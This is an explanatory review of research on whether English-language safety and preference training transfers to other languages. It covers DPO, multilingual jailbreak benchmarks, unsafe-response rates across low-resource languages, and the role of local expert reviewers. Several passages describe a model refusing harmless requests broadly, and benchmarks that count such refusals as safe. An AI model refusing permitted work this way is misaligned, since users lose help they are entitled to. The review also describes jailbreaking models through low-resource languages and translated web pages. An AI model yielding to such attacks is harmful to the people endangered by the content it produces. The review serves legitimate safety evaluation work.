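# Does English-language safety and preference training carry over to other languages, and does it reduce the need for local experts?

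## What does it mean for safety training to carry over from English to another language?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then adjust its behaviour with examples and judgments from people, so that it answers questions usefully and refuses requests for harmful help. Most of those examples and judgments are in English, but people use the finished models in hundreds of languages. Cross-lingual transfer is a change in a model's behaviour in one language caused by training in another. The more the training transfers, the more of this work developers can do in English, but they need someone who reads the other language wherever it doesn't transfer.

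### How developers train a model, and where people judge

Training begins with pretraining. The developer feeds the model text, much of it from the internet, and has the model guess the next token (a word or a piece of a word). After each guess, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Nobody grades answers at this stage. People only write the text and select it, and the engineers who select it often favour English heavily. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2024) reports that high-quality non-English text made up just over 5% of the pretraining data for Meta's Llama 3, spread across more than 30 languages.

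In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, the model learns to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, most of them in English.

The same contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting which one the contractors would prefer. OpenAI then trained the first model on a further 31,000 prompts, using the reward model instead of people to score its answers. The rankings therefore influenced many more answers than the contractors read. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment to the preferences of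 a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not claim to have captured human values in general. They also noticed that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data.

Training a separate reward model is laborious, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without it. Their method, DPO for short, starts from the same raw material, a prompt with two answers and a mark that says which is better. It also keeps the usual assumption about such marks, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between two hidden scores. In the older procedure, the best possible model for a given set of scores is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted by those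 scores. Rafailov and colleagues ran this relation backwards and read the scores off the model's own probabilities. One awkward term remains, but it depends on the prompt alone and cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. What is left is a loss, a number that training pushes down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \quad \text{where } s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

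Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model in training gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is that probability under a frozen copy from before preference training. So $s(y)$ is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if less probable. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method discourages moving away from the frozen copy. Training averages the loss over all pairs.

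Suppose a parent asks, in English, how much fever syrup to give a child. The preferred answer asks for the child's weight and the strength printed on the bottle before giving an amount, while the rejected answer gives an amount at once. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions equal 1, both logarithms are 0, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss is about 0.69. The update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. If the preferred answer becomes twice as probable as under the frozen copy and the rejected answer half as probable, then with $\beta$ at 0.5, the value Dang and colleagues used, $\sigma$ is two thirds and the loss is about 0.41. The pair's weight in the update also falls from one half to one third. If the probabilities had moved the wrong way by the same amounts, the weight would have risen to two thirds, so pairs that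 the model still puts in the wrong order affect the update most.

Nothing in the formula refers to language. If every prompt and answer in the data is English, the model's behaviour in Swahili can change only because the same parameters $\theta$ produce both languages. Researchers call training English-only when all the preference or safety data are in English, whatever languages the model was pretrained on. Experiments are needed to find out whether this training has any useful effect in Swahili.

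The marks on the pairs need not come from people either. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, about 900 in each. They used one model to generate more prompts from 100 of these per language, two models to answer them, and GPT-4 as an AI judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) to choose the better answer in each pair. Human judgment still enters this design earlier, in the choice of prompts and the instructions to the judge.

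### Resource levels and the unsafe-response rate

The amount of text in a language affects how well a model learns it. English and Spanish are high-resource languages, while low-resource languages such as Twi and Javanese have little text available for training. A widely spoken language can still be low-resource. For example, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) counts Bengali as low-resource, along with Swahili and Javanese. Researchers have not agreed on where to draw the boundary. That paper uses three levels, while *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, uses a six-class scale that runs from languages with strong industrial and government support to languages with virtually no digital footprint.

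Researchers usually measure safety by the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully. Papers often call this the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. Zhang and colleagues measured it with 315 harmful requests in each of ten languages. They gave each model every request ten times, had an AI judge score each answer from 5 (a safe refusal) to 1 (unsafe), and counted scores of 3 or below as unsafe. Across 61 combinations of model and settings, the rate ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

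A single percentage of this kind combines several causes, which Zhang and colleagues separate using a statistical method from school testing. A model may be lax in general, a request may be hard to recognise as harmful in any language, or the model may handle one language badly across all requests. It may also fail on one particular request in one language, for instance because of a mistranslation.

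A low unsafe-response rate can also be misleading. A model that fails to understand a harmful request and gives an irrelevant answer is counted as safe. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the one model family where they suspected it and found it in only 2.2% of cases. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) also requires the model to reply in the language of the question, which the unsafe-response rate doesn't measure. And because the rate covers only harmful requests, a model that refused everything would score 0%.

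### Three claims under one word

People who say that safety training "transfers" tend not to distinguish between three claims: that refusals carry over, that general answer quality carries over, and that correct local judgment carries over. A request from a mother in Mombasa shows how much these claims differ. She writes in Swahili that her child has a fever and that she has a bottle of syrup, and asks how much to give and at what hours.

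Someone else might ask, also in Swahili, how much of the same medicine would poison a relative. If refusals carry over, a model trained in English to refuse this request also refuses it in Swahili, while still answering the mother's question.

For general quality, the answer to her should be in clear Swahili, deal with what she asked, and ask for the child's weight if she left it out. How well general quality carries over on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) cites earlier work in which preference training on mostly English data made question answering in other languages worse, and other work in which a reward model for English summaries worked well for summaries in other languages.

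Local judgment is harder to see from outside, as the dose times show. Swahili speakers commonly count the hours from sunrise, so seven in the morning is *saa moja asubuhi*, the first hour, according to a Baylor University textbook. Converting between the two systems means adding or subtracting six hours. A model that translates "eight o'clock" word for word writes *saa nane*, which a Swahili reader takes to mean two o'clock. If every dose shifts by six hours, the interval between doses stays the same, but a dose meant for breakfast is no longer taken then. *Saa moja* can also mean "one hour", as in an instruction to take a medicine an hour before eating, which appears in a phrase list from DLIFLC, the US military's language school. An English-speaking reviewer who has the reply translated back may well read "eight o'clock" and see nothing wrong.

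The reply must also suit the person. *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical chatbots on simulated patients, includes a Kenyan user who writes short messages in Swahili mixed with English and expects advice in everyday words. Its rubric for Kenya requires that advice fit the user's condition, stage of life, place and practical circumstances, so a reply that gave the correct dose of a product no nearby shop sells would fail.

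What counts as harm can be just as local. Aakanksha and colleagues separate global harms, which people almost everywhere recognise, from local harms, which are recognisable only with knowledge of a particular community. One of their Filipino prompts asks why the Badjao should not be educated. The question may seem merely odd to a reader who does not know that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the Philippine school system has left out.

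### The jobs a reviewer does

"Human oversight" covers several kinds of work, and the case for doing them in English differs from one to the next.

- Writing training examples, as OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT. The writer must produce a good answer from nothing, which takes fluency and some knowledge of the subject.
- Comparing answers. This asks less of a person, since judging which of two replies is better is usually easier than writing one, and it supplies the pairs for reward models and DPO.
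- Finding new harms. The native speakers whom Aakanksha and colleagues paid were doing this when they wrote prompts that no existing English list contained.
- Grading tests. Two evaluators marked 300 answers to check the AI judge in the work of Zhang and colleagues; native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, and Google Translate stood in for native speakers in the other languages.
- Checking professional facts. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, a study in Rwanda, six senior doctors graded answers in English and Kinyarwanda. In Kenya, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, had panels of physicians rate accuracy, safety and fit with local circumstances separately.

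A fluent reader may still lack the knowledge to fact-check a model's answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. An AI judge flagged some of its test answers as dangerous, and a second AI model confirmed serious errors behind roughly 21 of 30 flags, many of them doses wrong by a factor of about ten. The author lacked the clinical training to confirm these findings and left them for clinicians to review. This kind of check needs an in-language expert, someone with professional or cultural knowledge who reads and judges answers in the language the model used.

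Reviewers who write or compare answers produce training data, and in principle their work on English answers could also improve a model's Swahili answers. Grading is different because it measures the quality of particular answers, so grades on English answers don't show how good the Swahili ones are. Even if training carried over very well, developers would still need some way to check that it had. The need for local reviewers could therefore shrink for writing and comparing but stay the same for grading.

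### Two positions

Those who expect English oversight to cover most of the need can point to two studies. Li and colleagues trained a small multilingual model with DPO on English pairs only. Across 17 languages, the chance that it would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Dang and colleagues found that English preference data improved general answers in other languages, although data in five languages did better. They also describe high-quality preference data as "virtually non-existent" in many languages, and collecting them from people is slow and expensive. A developer who waited for native-speaking annotators in every language would leave many languages with no safety training. On this view, a developer should do most of the work in English and use local experts' limited time for whatever fails to carry over.

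The opposing view is that nothing can replace judgment in the language itself. Krasnodębska and colleagues call it a dangerous and largely untested assumption that safety behaviour from a high-resource language will generalise to others, especially those that are culturally distant or have little data. They argue that what counts as harmful depends on culture and circumstance, and that translated tests miss local risks. An AI judge may also reproduce the blind spots of the models it grades. Governments have expressed a milder form of this concern. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), presents a joint test of models in several languages, including Kiswahili, as a response to English-centred training and testing that may leave gaps elsewhere. Kenya took part, according to *Improving international testing of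 foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry.

The two camps disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they often rely on different evidence. Li and colleagues restrict their result to toxic language and acknowledge that earlier studies found only limited transfer for refusing malicious requests. They also did not test any of the low-resource languages that worry critics most. On the critics' side, 86% of the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed tested models without training any. Such tests can show that a model is less safe in Swahili than in English, but not how much less safe it would have been in Swahili without the English training, or how much a few hundred Swahili examples would have helped.

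## Are current models less safe in languages other than English?

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* that OpenAI's GPT-4 was much more likely to answer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in English. Many researchers expect the same of newer models. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety remains significantly weaker in those languages. In tests of newer models, many answer more harmful requests in low-resource languages, but some answer more in English, and the size of the gap depends on which languages researchers choose and how they count harmful answers.

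### The Stanford study

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University made the most detailed measurement. They used MultiJail, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023). It contains 315 requests covering 18 kinds of harm, with each request available in English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese.

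The Stanford team tested 16 models from five families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and DeepSeek. They ran most models at four settings that vary how randomly the model chooses each word, for a total of 61 configurations. They collected ten answers to each prompt, about 1.9 million in all.

Ten answers per prompt cost ten times as much as one, but a model may refuse a request and then comply with the same request a minute later. To see how much this matters, the team simulated answers that all depended on a single underlying trait. The strongest pattern in the simulated data accounted for 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten.

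To separate the causes of unsafe answers, they used item response theory, the method from school testing. It treats each configuration as a pupil and each request as an exam question, and gives the probability of a safe answer as

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[(\theta + \delta) - (\beta + \gamma + \tau)]\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and the other symbols have these meanings:

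- $\theta$ is the configuration's general safety.
- $\delta$ is the configuration's departure from that level in one language. A negative value means that it is less safe there than its general level would suggest.
- $\beta$ is the difficulty of the request in English, so a high value means that many models answer it unsafely.
- $\gamma$ is the extra difficulty that a language adds to every request, for every model.
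- $\tau$ is the extra difficulty of one particular request in one particular language. A bad translation of a single prompt would raise $\tau$ for that prompt.
- $\alpha$ is how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones.

English is the reference language, so $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero there. Suppose a configuration has $\theta = 2$ and a request has $\beta = -1$ and $\alpha = 1$. In English the bracket equals 3, and $\sigma(3)$ is about 0.95, so the configuration answers unsafely about 5% of the time. Now suppose that in Swahili $\gamma$ is 0.3, $\tau$ for this request is 0.5, and $\delta$ for this configuration is −0.2. The bracket falls to 2, and the chance of an unsafe answer rises to about 12%. For another configuration with the same $\theta$ but a $\delta$ of +1.2, the bracket would be 3.4 and the chance of an unsafe answer about 3%. That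 configuration would be safer in Swahili than in English, even though $\gamma$ and $\tau$, which apply to every configuration, make the request harder in Swahili.

The answers alone don't determine how much of a difference between languages to attribute to $\gamma$ and how much to $\tau$. If all Swahili requests were somewhat harder, raising $\gamma$ once or raising $\tau$ for every request would fit the answers equally well. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held $\tau$ close to zero for them. For the remaining requests, the estimate of $\tau$ stayed near zero unless there was strong evidence otherwise. They acknowledge that their method of picking the 40 is a rule of thumb.

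They also tested whether the formula could predict answers that were not used to fit it. When they held back all the answers in one language, it scored 0.875 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while methods that relied on average rates for each language did no better than guessing. When they held back a whole model family, looking up past rates for each request in each language worked slightly better than the formula, scoring 0.863 against 0.834. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting answers in a new language than answers from a new developer's model.

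### The models that were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 had their highest unsafe-response rate in English. They came from three of the five families.

| Model family | Unsafe-response rate, all ten languages | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | none |
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | none |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | all 16 |
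| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | all 4 |

Grok accounts for most of this. Its configurations answered 22.0% of the English requests unsafely, compared with 12.3% of the Bengali ones. For the eight Grok configurations that answer without working through intermediate steps first, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Grok's English rate was high enough to make English the least safe language in the whole dataset. The count of 22 also overstates how many separate models behave this way, because each model was run in four settings. The 16 Grok configurations are only four models, and the DeepSeek ones are a single model.

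Grok's answers in Bengali don't seem to have been safer merely because it misunderstood the requests and gave harmless nonsense. Zhang and colleagues had a second model sort Grok's safe answers into real refusals and failures of understanding. The failures were rare (the 2.2% figure above), and after correcting for them, English was still 6 to 9 percentage points less safe than every low-resource language. The team also read 300 prompts and answers from the configurations that did worst in English. Typically, the English answer complied in detail, while the answer in the low-resource language was a short refusal.

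Another possibility is that requests originally written in English work better in English. To check, the Stanford team used XSafety, a benchmark of about 28,000 prompts in ten languages and 14 categories of harm. Its makers translated the prompts with Google Translate, whereas MultiJail's used native speakers. The team tested 53 configurations on 3,080 of the XSafety prompts, leaving out eight Gemini configurations because of technical errors, and again found 22 that were least safe in English.

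Eight Grok configurations showed the reversal on MultiJail but not on XSafety, and eight GPT configurations did the opposite, so the match is less exact than it looks. The XSafety run also collected only one answer per prompt, a method the team's own simulation had shown to be noisy. The reversal is unlikely to be specific to MultiJail, since it appeared on both benchmarks, but which models show it evidently depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the mechanism, though they suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety.

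A Grok model answered harmful requests less often in Bengali than in English, but this doesn't show that its safety training carried over. Its English safeguards were weak, since it answered more than a third of the harmful English requests. The GPT models are a better test of transfer because their English safeguards were stronger, and they often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

Some requests are also harder to handle safely than a language's average suggests. Zhang and colleagues left out the 40 reference requests and counted how many of the other 275 were harder to handle safely than in English, beyond the general effect of the language. The share was 44% in Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The worst cases were more often about theft, property crime and weapons than about abstract topics such as discrimination. Answers also varied more from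 one attempt to the next in low-resource languages, so a tester who asks only once in Javanese may record a refusal for a request that the same model would answer on a later try.

The models with the best and worst scores in each family were mostly small, fast versions such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The same developers' largest models may behave differently. The study also left out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, whose parameters anyone can download.

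### The study of 79 languages

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, reports a much larger gap. He tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and looked only at requests that a model had handled safely in English. On average across the other languages, each model answered between 21.9% and 44.4% of those requests unsafely. Failures were most common in certain language families, which were largely the same for every model.

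Migone has a commercial interest in the subject, as a vice-president of Welo Data (2026), a company that sells multilingual testing. An earlier article on the company's website, *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. The company took English prompts from several public benchmarks, including MultiJail, and translated them with commercial software, and people checked samples. The ten models produced about 210,000 answers, which works out to roughly 266 prompts per model in each language, and an automated grader marked each answer safe or unsafe.

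Across all requests, not just those selected by their English result, the unsafe-response rate rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in the worst-affected models and by 6 to 9 points in the less affected ones. A few models changed less, but they were unsafe in every language, including English. For requests involving hate and discrimination, where English safeguards were strongest, the rate rose from under 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages.

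The company also found that the odds of an unsafe answer (unsafe answers divided by safe ones) were 60% to 90% higher in the Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan families of Africa than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If a model answered 20% of requests unsafely in the Indo-European languages, it would answer 29% to 32% unsafely in the African ones. Word order, the only grammatical feature the company examined, made no meaningful difference. The company thinks the amount of available text matters more.

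### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of languages explains part of the difference. The Stanford team classified only three of its ten languages as low-resource. In its later ranking of models, Welo Data puts two of those three, Bengali and Swahili, in the middle tier, so by that standard the Stanford team tested almost no low-resource languages. Swahili is the only Niger-Congo language among the ten, and it has far more text than most languages in that family.

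The overall comparison between English and other languages also depends on which models were tested. More than a quarter of the Stanford configurations use Grok, whose English results are unusually bad, and this makes English look worse relative to other languages.

Garbled translations could make Migone's figures too high or too low. If software makes a harmful request unrecognisable, a model may miss the danger and answer it, or it may give an irrelevant reply that a grader counts as safe. Migone reports that translation tended to break down in the same languages where models looked least safe, so he can't tell how much of the ranking by language is due to poor translation and how much to weaker safety. The differences between models remained under every control he applied, and they are better evidence of real differences in safety because all the models received the same translations.

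The rest of the difference comes from counting only requests that the model answered safely in English. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 100 of 1,000 harmful requests in English and to 100 of the same 1,000 in Twi, a rate of 10% in both languages. Migone's measure would set aside the 100 English failures and count how many of the other 900 requests the model answered unsafely in Twi. The result depends on how many requests the model answered unsafely in both languages.

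| Overlap between English and Twi failures | Unsafe in Twi, out of 900 | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same 100 requests fail in both | 0 | 0% |
| The failures are unrelated | 90 | 10% |
| No request fails in both | 100 | 11.1% |

So chance alone can give a model that is equally unsafe in the two languages a conditional rate of 10% or slightly more. If the model answers every harmful request unsafely one time in ten, at random, then repeating the 900 "safe" requests in English would also yield about 90 unsafe answers. A second English run would be a useful control, as would the reverse calculation, which counts the English failures among requests that were safe in Twi. In this example, the reverse calculation gives the same rates as the table.

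This effect can't account for all of Migone's result, however. If a model's unsafe-response rate is $p$ in both languages, its conditional rate can be at most $p/(1-p)$, reached when no request fails in both. For the conditional rate to reach 21.9%, the bottom of Migone's range, $p$ would have to be at least 18%, and for it to reach 44.4%, the top, at least 31%. A model at the top of the range must therefore either have answered nearly a third of the English requests unsafely or have been less safe in the other languages. Welo Data's ordinary rates, which involve no such selection, also rose outside English.

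The choice of condition makes it hard to say which model is safest. Migone compared three ways of conditioning that should all estimate the same quantity. Nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the method, although their answers were the same. A buyer who chose a model by its rank would be relying partly on a detail of the calculation.

Welo Data's later ranking has a different weakness. It compares nine models in 51 languages, and the company reports that all nine became less safe outside English. But the company chose the 50 prompts to make the gap between English and low-resource languages as wide as possible, and it favored low-resource languages where the gap was already large. The test can therefore show which models fail on known weak points, but it gives little evidence of how often an ordinary harmful request would succeed. With only 50 English prompts per model, even a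 model with a perfect English score could have a true unsafe-response rate of up to about 7%.

### Smaller tests on other models

Open-weight models fit the traditional view better than the models in the Stanford study. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports results in ten languages on plain requests from HarmBench, another English benchmark. English was the safest language for the open models but one of the least safe for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, which is independent evidence that the reversal is not limited to Grok. Models tended to be safer in languages where they did better on general tasks (a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the unsafe-response rate).

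*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on 75 HarmBench requests. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and five to eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 35 out of 375 (9.3%) across those five languages. Zero out of 75 is compatible with a true English rate of up to about 5%, so the real gap could be smaller. Software did both the translating and the grading, and according to the paper, it is unknown how much of the gap came from either.

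The gap was even narrower in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), which tested models on MultiJail requests in English and four low-resource languages. Every model had its lowest unsafe-response rate in English, but only DeepSeek exceeded 10% in any language (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili). The differences between languages were not statistically significant for any single model.

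The DeepSeek result is hard to reconcile with the Stanford study, where DeepSeek had an overall rate of about 3% and did worst in English. Both teams started from the same English requests and tested Swahili. The difference could come from the model version, the translations or the grader. Until someone repeats the two tests side by side, anyone making a claim about how DeepSeek behaves in Swahili should say which test it is based on.

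### Low rates without safety

The Stanford check found little sign that models were safe only because they had failed to understand. The results were different in Yoruba, a language spoken in Nigeria and Benin. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba. Three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Aya 101, refused a significant share of harmful prompts in English but none in Yoruba. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English.

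In English and Pidgin, models that refused more often gave fewer harmful answers, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.97. In Yoruba the correlation was only −0.41, because some models neither refused nor understood the request, and their muddled replies did no harm. If a developer later improves such a model's Yoruba without adding safety training, the model may begin to give harmful answers that it previously lacked the language to write. The paper recommends reporting how often a model understood the request alongside its unsafe-response rate.

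Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash both understood the prompts well in all three languages and rarely answered them harmfully. The Yoruba failures therefore don't show that models must be unsafe in languages with little available text.

A model can also get a low unsafe-response rate by refusing broadly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measures refusals of harmless requests worded much like harmful ones. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B refused many of them in every language, and the paper attributes the model's near-zero unsafe-response rate to this broad refusal. MultiJail doesn't penalise refusing harmless requests and sometimes rewards it. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model rate how harmful MultiJail's 315 requests are, and it rated 45 of them harmless or mostly harmless. One of the 45 asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details online, and a model that refuses to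 help with this is counted as safe.

### Models that use tools

In all the tests so far, the model answers from the request alone. Many models now also search the web and open pages, which may be in a different language from the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tests ten models in this situation. The harmful requests were in English, and the models opened either an English page or a page translated into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili.

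Although the user wrote in English, closed models refused, warned or redirected the user less often when the pages they opened were translated into another language (43.2% of answers, down from 49.1%). The share also fell for small open models, from 21.6% to 14.1%, but rose slightly for mid-sized open models, from 31.6% to 33.4%.

### Tests by governments and developers

Governments have begun to run their own multilingual tests. Public bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part in an exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested safeguards in five categories of harm, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). With that many prompts, testers can compare kinds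 of harm within a language, which a set of 75 requests is too small to allow. But because the prompts are translations, it is hard to tell a weak safeguard from a bad translation, as in Migone's study.

The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In its brief, it acknowledges that safety training can be less effective when people write in other languages, particularly low-resource ones, or mix languages in one prompt. It treats this as a security problem, focusing on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats. For such threats, a gap in Yoruba or Javanese also endangers people who speak neither language, because someone doesn't have to be a native speaker to exploit it.

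## What happens when a model is trained on English preferences alone?

Researchers can measure transfer directly by training a model on English data only and comparing its answers in other languages before and after. In such experiments, English data made models much less toxic in other languages and their answers slightly better in general. Refusals also carried over well on average, but one large model still answered many harmful requests in Slovenian and Slovak.

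### Toxic language

Li and colleagues found the clearest transfer to other languages. They used DPO to train six models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then tested the models on RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 text openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations. Professionals translated some of the openings from English, and writers composed others for a particular language. Each model continued every opening 25 times, and Perspective API, an automatic scorer, rated the toxicity of the results in 17 languages.

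The main measure is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so rare failures add up. A model that writes something toxic 2.5% of the time has about a 47% chance of doing so at least once in 25 attempts, which is roughly where the smallest model started.

| Model | Toxic at least once in 25, before | After English DPO | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
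| mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya 23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

The effect looks weaker in the larger models, but Li and colleagues didn't train all six in the same way. They adjusted every parameter of the two smallest models. For the others they used QLoRA, which uses fewer computing resources and trains only a small set of added parameters, here less than 2% of the total. They think this is very likely why the larger models improved less, so the table is poor evidence that transfer weakens with size. Both Llama models were pretrained mostly on English text, and English preference data still reduced their toxicity in the other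 languages.

The training also seemed to make the models' text less fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a second language model, rose by between 13% and 37%. Continuations became more alike, especially in the larger models. The larger BLOOM model lost little general knowledge, and its scores on three standard tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese moved by less than one percentage point.

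Li and colleagues compared each model only with its own version before training. They didn't train any model on Korean pairs, for example, so their results don't show how training on Korean pairs would have compared with training on English ones for reducing toxicity in Korean. This comparison matters most for the languages where toxicity fell least, which in mGPT were Hindi, Korean and Czech. The study also covered only languages that the toxicity scorer, Perspective API, supports, and these all have a fair amount of text. Li and colleagues did not examine how far toxicity specific to one culture fell. If a model insulted a local minority in terms that the scorer didn't recognise, the text would have counted as clean both before and after training.

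### General answer quality

Dang and colleagues looked beyond avoiding toxic words and asked whether English preference data makes a model's answers better overall. They started from Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter model that Cohere had pretrained and fine-tuned in 23 languages. Cohere had not preference-trained it, so the effect of the new data was easier to isolate.

One experiment compared models trained on three sets of 50,000 prompts. The first set was entirely English, the second had 10,000 prompts each in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese, and the third covered 23 languages with about 2,200 prompts each. Because the sets were the same size, a difference between the models can't come from one being trained on more data.

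Some models were trained with DPO and others with RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning. In RLOO, the model writes two answers to each prompt during training, a reward model scores both, and the update makes the higher-scoring answer more probable.

GPT-4 Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Aya on 200 test instructions per language. The RLOO model trained only on English data won 46.3% of the comparisons in the other languages and lost 39.3%, and the rest were ties. After training on five languages, the RLOO model won 54.9% in the remaining 18. Because the judge could declare ties, the table gives the margin, meaning wins minus losses in percentage points.

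| Training data (50,000 prompts) | Method | Margin in English | Margin in languages left out of training | Margin across all 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 18.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| English only | RLOO | 9.0 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Five languages | DPO | 22.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Five languages | RLOO | 25.0 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| All 23 languages | DPO | 8.0 | none left out | 9.9 |
| All 23 languages | RLOO | 16.0 | none left out | 16.0 |

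English-only DPO helped a great deal in English but hardly at all in other languages. Its margin of 2.0 there comes from 4,400 comparisons, 200 in each of 22 languages. Even if the comparisons were all independent, chance could move the margin by about 2.7 points in either direction, so there may have been no improvement. The RLOO margin of 7.3 is less likely to be due to chance. Dang and colleagues suggest that a model that writes its own answers during training learns something that applies beyond the training prompts.

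The English column is less reliable because it is based on only 200 comparisons per run, so chance alone could account for 12 or 13 points. These results don't establish that DPO works better than RLOO in English.

Dang and colleagues built their preference pairs in a way that probably favoured the multilingual runs. For each prompt, one Cohere model answered directly in the prompt's language. A second answered in English, and software translated its answer. Cohere's reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91% of the time, so most non-English pairs rewarded answers written directly in the language over translated ones. The English pairs couldn't train this preference because neither answer was a translation. That difference may explain part of the five-language run's advantage, and other kinds of pairs might show a smaller gap.

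The test also leaves out much of what a local reader would care about. Its makers avoided instructions with cultural or geographic references. Software translated most of the remaining instructions, and professionals corrected the translations in five languages. A better score shows that the judge preferred the new answers when the questions were general, but it is weak evidence about advice that depends on where the user lives.

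### English judgments of answers in other languages

A developer can train a reward model on English ratings and use it to score answers in another language, instead of training a model on English answers. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reuse Your Rewards*. In their main experiments, the model had already learned from example answers in the target language, such as Spanish, and wrote its new answers in that language. Only the human ratings used to train the reward model came from English. The training was therefore not English-only, but the setup isolates the step of comparing answers.

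The study covered two tasks, summarization and open-ended conversation. It had human ratings of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, but enough ratings of conversations only in English, Spanish and Russian. The researchers used the reward model in two ways. In one, they changed the language model itself through reinforcement learning. In the other, called best-of-n, the unchanged language model wrote several answers and the reward model picked the one with the highest score.

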